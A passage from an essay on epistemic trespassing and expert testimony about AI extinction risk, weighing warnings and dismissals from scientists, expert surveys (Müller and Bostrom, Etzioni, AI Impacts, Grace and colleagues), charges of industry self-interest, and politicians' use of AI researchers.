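The same standard applies to outside scientists who dismiss the risk. When Tyson and Bill Nye made light of Musk's fears, neither had published research on controlling AI systems. Ryan Calo, the law professor who called the existential threat a distraction, was better qualified to judge how policymakers should use their time. But whether they can safely ignore the threat depends partly on how likely it is, which is not a legal question.

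Outsiders may also dismiss a simpler claim than the one specialists are making. A commenter in *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* complains that scientists who claim to have solved an old philosophical problem have often solved their own version of it. Someone who objects that robots have no reason to hate people makes a similar mistake, because they are answering the warning as films present it.

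A reader who discounts both the warnings and the dismissals should stay close to whatever estimate of extinction risk they had good reason to hold before hearing either, which need not be 50 percent.

### Ten warnings and one book

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, can express the weight of a warning as a number. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a certain scientist is 1.5 times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. When the scientist gives one, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5:

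1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, which is a probability of 1/7, or about 14%.

A speaker's expertise affects how much their warning should change a reader's belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If a specialist is three times as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it isn't, their warning should raise that to 25%. A warning from someone who would have given it either way should leave it at 10%. A scientist's warning is usually weaker evidence outside their field, but it can still be some evidence.

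Ten such warnings from scientists who reached their views independently would have a much larger effect:

1/9 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4, which is a probability of about 86%.

This reasoning would be mistaken if all ten had taken their view from the same book. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that their agreement adds no evidence for his view. If nine of the ten scientists accepted the book's conclusion in this way, the reader's belief should stay at about 14%.

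Real people usually fall somewhere between the guru's followers and ten independent witnesses. Each of the other nine might be slightly critical, and so 1.05 times as likely to agree with the book when it was right as when it was wrong. The ten warnings together would then bring the reader's estimate to about 21%.

Goldman points out that someone who accepts another person's argument after looking hard for flaws does add weight to it. So whether today's speakers would have noticed if their ideas were wrong matters more than the fact that many borrowed them from Bostrom or I. J. Good. An AI researcher is more likely than a physicist to notice a mistake about AI.

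Readers also seldom hear about the scientists who gave no warning. Suppose a reporter could ask 40 scientists, each with a 30% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. About 12 would give a warning if the danger were real, and about eight if it were not. Ten warnings is halfway between the two, so a reader who initially thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should hardly change that estimate. A reader who saw only the ten warnings, and didn't know about the other 30 scientists, would wrongly raise it to 86%. Lists of signatories have the same weakness, because organisers rarely publish the names of people who declined.

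### Questions to ask about a quoted expert

Goldman suggests that non-experts choose between rival experts by considering five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests, and their past record.

Levy objects that people need expertise to use these tests properly. A polished speaker may win a debate against someone who knows more, and only an insider can tell whether a consensus is healthy agreement or groupthink. He thinks that in practice people extend trust from institutions they already rely on. He advises them to "trust well", but admits this may not be very useful advice.

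His objection is hard to answer when specialists disagree. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, so a reader cannot tell from their credentials which of them is right about extinction. It is easier to tell an outsider from a specialist, since anybody can look up whether a speaker has published research on AI. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* similarly concludes that judges and jurors can often recognise a trespasser from credentials and track record.

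With those limits in mind, a reader can still ask:

- Which part of the claim has this person studied?
- Do they answer the other side's best points? Goldman thinks a listener who cannot judge the evidence can still notice when only one speaker has a reply, though a quick reply may just show practice in debating.
- Who agrees with them, and did those people check the argument for themselves?
- Who vouches for them, and for what? With a prize such as Hinton's Nobel, readers have to find out which work it rewarded.
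- What do they stand to gain? Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for.
- What have they predicted before? A non-expert cannot calculate the date of an eclipse but can see whether it happens, and Goldman thinks such records may be the best evidence available. Good was wrong about the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine. Wiener's friends did better on chess, since the program Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, within the period they had predicted.

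## Did famous outsiders help or harm the standing of AI safety research?

AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems under control and acting as people intend, was a very small field when Hawking spoke about AI in 2014. He and Musk brought it more attention than its specialists had. Some prominent AI researchers disliked this attention, complaining that the people raising the alarm did not work on AI and were making it look like the plot of a film.

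The first complaint became hard to sustain once surveys found that many AI researchers took the danger seriously. Critics now more often say that the people giving warnings have something to gain. Famous outsiders probably helped the field get a hearing, but it is hard to say how much, because Bostrom's book and progress in AI also helped.

### "They don't work in AI themselves"

Three weeks before Hawking's BBC interview, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, complained about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" and told readers to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). A Roomba can find its way around furniture, he wrote, but it doesn't know that people exist. He argued that an evil AI would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and he thought it a mistake to worry about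 anyone building one in the next few hundred years.

Brooks later named Hawking and Rees as people who call AI an existential threat and said that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. A member of a Tesla owners' forum copied the remark into the thread *FSD very far away due to regulations?*.

Brooks's experience was good evidence of what robots could not do in 2014, but much weaker evidence of how long that would last. He undercut his own timescale in the same article by citing a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, his own timescale was also a guess, and working in AI gave him little advantage over Hawking in predicting when human-level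 AI would arrive.

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam made the same complaint about Musk, Hawking and Gates. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that, as far as he knew, none of them had worked substantially with AI, and he quoted AI researchers who were not worried. One was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought popular fears confused intelligence with autonomy.

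Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that writers kept quoting the same few unworried researchers. His Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed twelve others, including Turing, Good, Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The list also included Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through rewards. Sutton had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

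Alexander's list of twelve names was enough to disprove the claim that no serious AI researcher took the subject seriously, but he picked the names by hand, so the list cannot show how common their views were. Not everyone on it was clearly worried, because he accepted people who had made strong statements about either extreme danger or the early arrival of superhuman AI. Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Imperial College had described Murray Shanahan, its AI professor, as less pessimistic than Hawking a few months earlier.

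Alexander also recalled that the objection had changed. Around 2007, he wrote, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people objected instead that these were not real experts. Alexander was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what Brooks and Naam wrote.

They may also have made AI researchers harder to see, as Russell was behind Hawking in the headline of May 2014.

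### Etzioni's survey and Russell's reply

In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking 193 senior researchers, all Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published the results in MIT Technology Review, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

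Russell was one of the people who had answered "more than 25 years." He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked about a date, not a threat, and had counted a distant date as a lack of concern. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

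Etzioni was criticizing Bostrom, who had surveyed AI researchers about the danger. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey, which ran in 2012 and 2013, before Hawking's warnings could have influenced the answers. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person, then to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

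Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%. That figure is too high to represent AI researchers in general, because 115 of the 170 responses came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. People at the conferences on human-level AI averaged 24%. The 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers averaged 8%, and members of the Greek AI association averaged 6%.

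Dafoe and Russell preferred a broader measure, noting that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. With 29 replies, that could be as few as 15 people. The result is still better evidence than Etzioni's about whether AI researchers saw a danger, because it comes from a question about danger.

People could raise the alarm without believing that superintelligence was close. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote for the World Economic Forum in December 2014 that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted safety work to start early because they thought the problem would take decades to solve. Brooks's argument that progress would be slow therefore addressed Hawking's tone more than Muehlhauser and Bostrom's case.

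In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He was glad that everyone agreed the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not change his mind about the risk.

Some AI researchers had expressed concern long before famous outsiders issued their warnings. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

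### What thousands of AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run a series of much larger surveys. Slate Star Codex reported that 352 of the 1,634 researchers AI Impacts approached in 2016 responded. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, thought they represented the field better than the attendees of Bostrom's "weird futurist conferences" did. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), by AI Impacts, records that Dafoe worked on that survey too, so at least one person behind it had a side in the argument.

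The largest published edition of the survey dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. All respondents divided 100% probability among the same kind of five outcomes. Each also answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

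| Survey | Replies | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Probability of "existential catastrophe" | Mean 18%, or 8% among the most-cited researchers |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 (41%) | Date of superintelligence | 67.5% said more than 25 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (22%) | Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Median 5% |
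| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 (15%) | The same, and probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% on one wording |

Half of the respondents in 2023 gave a figure of 5% or less on most of the questions. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2% on the plainest wording, as Kestin and Soares note. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though many of them did not rule out a disaster.

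Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which Hawking had borrowed from Good. The typical respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right, so AI researchers evidently took it seriously. But the typical respondent saw only a 10% chance that vastly superhuman AI would arrive within two years of human-level AI.

Only 15% of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI might have been more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" rather than extinction, and the group paid people to respond. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced that result.

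This answers the charge of bias well, but it weakens the 5% as expert opinion. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about a subject is not much of an authority on it, and may say 5% to mean "unlikely". The respondents' other forecasts were also inconsistent. As a group, they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2047, but every job only by about 2116.

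The survey is strong evidence against the claim that nobody in AI is worried, which is how Grace uses it, but weak evidence that the chance of extinction is 5%. Grace and colleagues themselves describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many of the AI experts it surveyed knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Reading about safety may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Either way, Brooks's complaint can also be made about AI experts, because researchers who have built AI have not necessarily studied whether people can control it.

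AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was the same in 2016 and 2023. ChatGPT and two famous open letters did not change it, so Hawking's interview probably did little to raise or lower their private estimates either.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". A more recent survey of AI researchers appeared in November 2026. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The question was about policy, so the result cannot be compared with the 5%, but it does show support for a slowdown from within the field.

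### Science fiction and the Luddite award

The other early complaint was that Hawking and Musk made AI sound like science fiction. Brooks listed the films he had in mind, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *I, Robot*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, took up the theme in a debate on whether the concerns of Musk, Gates and Hawking were "hyperbole". ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) describes the debate.

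That December, ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for its annual Luddite award, including "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse". ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won a month-long public vote with 27%. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, named Musk and Hawking and said that talk of doomsday "spooks policymakers and the public" and is likely to reduce support for AI research.

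The award was odd, since Atkinson himself said that neither man was really a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a reply on a computing association's blog, calls the award "dumb" and says that the previous year's prize went to American states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Another 2015 nominee was the campaign to ban "killer robots", and Hawking had signed a letter that summer supporting a ban.

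Atkinson and Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions distracted people from the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell answered that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity, which people can only enjoy if somebody prevents the meltdown.

Investors and governments have put far more money into AI since 2016, so Atkinson's prediction was wrong. But he was worried about AI research in general, and AI safety research could still have suffered if young researchers avoided it for fear of seeming to believe in robots from films.

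There is some evidence of such embarrassment. Russell wrote, in a passage on Slate Star Codex, that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. People who agree only in private presumably see some risk in saying so publicly. It is much less clear that Hawking created that risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a panel of AI researchers who were already sceptical of futurists' "radical views" in 2009, and British tabloids were joking about "Terminator studies" in 2012. The association with films existed before Hawking's warnings, though he probably made it more familiar.

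### Attention, money and recruits

The clearest benefit was attention. *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 editorial reposted by The Stream, said the old dread of our own creations had "taken on new weight" because a famous cosmologist, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and the founder of Microsoft were voicing it. It called them "hardly Luddites", though ITIF's voters disagreed a few months later. Only one of the three was a scientist, so the compliment was not mainly to science.

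Musk, a businessman, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. He had already publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom, so the book influenced his gift at least as much as any physicist's warning did. Hawking's support probably made the cause look more respectable, but that does not mean it persuaded Musk to donate.

Tegmark has a better claim than Hawking to have helped the standing of AI safety research. He was still known as a cosmologist when the institute he leads received Musk's gift. Running an organisation may have been the most valuable thing an outside scientist did for the field in those years, although it is less visible than giving an interview and takes much longer.

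The institute also brought AI researchers together in January 2017 for a private meeting at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their own work. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that leading figures in AI attended, including LeCun, who did not share Musk's fears. It also calls Musk an "imperfect messenger". If Musk and Hawking had badly damaged the subject's reputation, LeCun and his colleagues would have had an easy excuse to stay away.

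It is hardest to show what brought new people into the field. Several researchers on Alexander's list had explained their interest before Hawking spoke. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College, dated his to 2006 and credited Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and rapid progress in his own subject. Alexander became interested around 2007. Hinton spoke out in 2023, nine years after Hawking but months after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests the technology did more to change his mind than any celebrity did.

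People who entered the field in 2015 or 2016 may be different. The obvious way to find out is to ask them what they read and heard first. Many would probably name Bostrom's book, which some might have read only because Hawking or Musk was in the news.

### From ignorance to interest

By September 2026 reporters presented the speakers' ties to AI as the reason to listen to them. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) identified Hubinger by his employer, and the headline over Chivers's report used the phrase "top AI pioneers". Critics could no longer say that such people knew nothing about AI, and they have more often asked who benefits since Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023.

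The suspicion is older than that. The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?*, written when Musk was still the best-known speaker on the subject, said that talk of an "existential threat" attracts generous funding and a chance to "rub shoulders with the tech elite". In 2023, critics directed the charge at companies making money from AI rather than at people receiving funding.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, gives the fullest version of the argument that extinction warnings serve AI companies. In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have a new method, which is to talk about a possible catastrophe.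 Such talk, he says, makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that executives who signed the pause letter did not pause.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) comes from the opposite political direction. It defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. It argues that editors compete to publish the most outlandish claims, and that frightened politicians will pass strict rules that prevent useful inventions. Its examples include Yudkowsky, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Tegmark, whom it introduces as president of the Future of Life Institute and not as a physicist.

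These two accounts are hard to reconcile. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings protect AI companies from regulation, while Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors think they will bring too much of it. Both effects could occur in different places, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would take a considerable gamble by announcing that its product might kill everyone. Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry has always played down its risks.

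The accusation of self-interest also fits some speakers much better than others. It is reasonable against Altman, but it explains little about Hinton and Coxon, who had both left their companies, and nothing about Turing or Good, who described the danger decades before AI companies existed. It is weak against outside scientists such as Rees.

The Center for AI Safety has also acted against what Kayser-Bril takes to be the industry's interest. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how it helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. The governor rejected the bill in 2024. Bareis and his co-authors dislike it for a different reason, because they think such bills direct politicians towards speculative dangers and away from present ones. (Experiments on individual readers have found no consistent sign of that kind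 of distraction, though they did not test politicians.)

Kayser-Bril offers no document or witness showing that companies planned this. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story benefited them, which is plausible. But a company can profit from a true warning. A reader who suspects Altman's motives has reason to ignore him and look for an independent source, and still has to find out whether the danger is real.

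Other critics object to estimates of "p(doom)", the AI industry's jargon for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) grants that Hubinger is an expert but objects that his figure has no data behind it. Her objection would apply equally to an expert who put the chance at one in a million, so it is a reason to distrust precise figures, not to feel safe. It also doesn't depend on the speaker's field.

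### Whom politicians listen to

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril notes that a few seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up, and says she later pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He sees this as evidence that the strategy worked. The order of events gives his view some support, but politicians had other reasons to regulate AI companies lightly, including the fear of falling behind the United States.

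Kayser-Bril also contrasts the speech with official documents from 2016 and 2021, where he found no mention of societal collapse as a risk of AI. But Galanos found that proposals from 2016 often cited Hawking. Both findings can be true if officials mentioned Hawking as a sign of public interest and then wrote about other things. By 2023 the head of the Commission was using the warning itself.

She was quoting a joint text, not a physicist. The Commission chose an AI researcher, Bengio, to help write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Bareis and colleagues report that he became chair of one of the working groups in 2024. They also say that "well-acclaimed scientists" give the idea of existential risk legitimacy and media attention. Their examples are Hinton, Bengio, Bostrom, Harari, Altman and Musk, none of whom made their name in physics or biology.

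American senators made a similar choice on 16 September 2026, when they held a closed-door briefing on the dangers of AI with Hinton among the experts. According to Ma, he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wanted independent evaluators to test AI models, and compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

Hinton said that one argument that impressed the lawmakers was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe before companies can sell them. Senators already know how that agency works, and they can support the same kind of check for AI without deciding how likely extinction is. Hinton's reputation may have helped him reach the lawmakers, but the argument would have been just as good from someone less famous.

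In these cases, politicians turned to AI researchers or to a joint statement, and outside scientists appeared at most among the signatories. But a handful of prominent events cannot show that politicians have stopped citing outside scientists. A count of how often legislators have named Hawking, Rees, Hinton and Bengio in debates since 2014 would be much better evidence, and could be made from public parliamentary records. Rees does not depend on being cited, since he sits in the House of Lords and can raise the subject himself.
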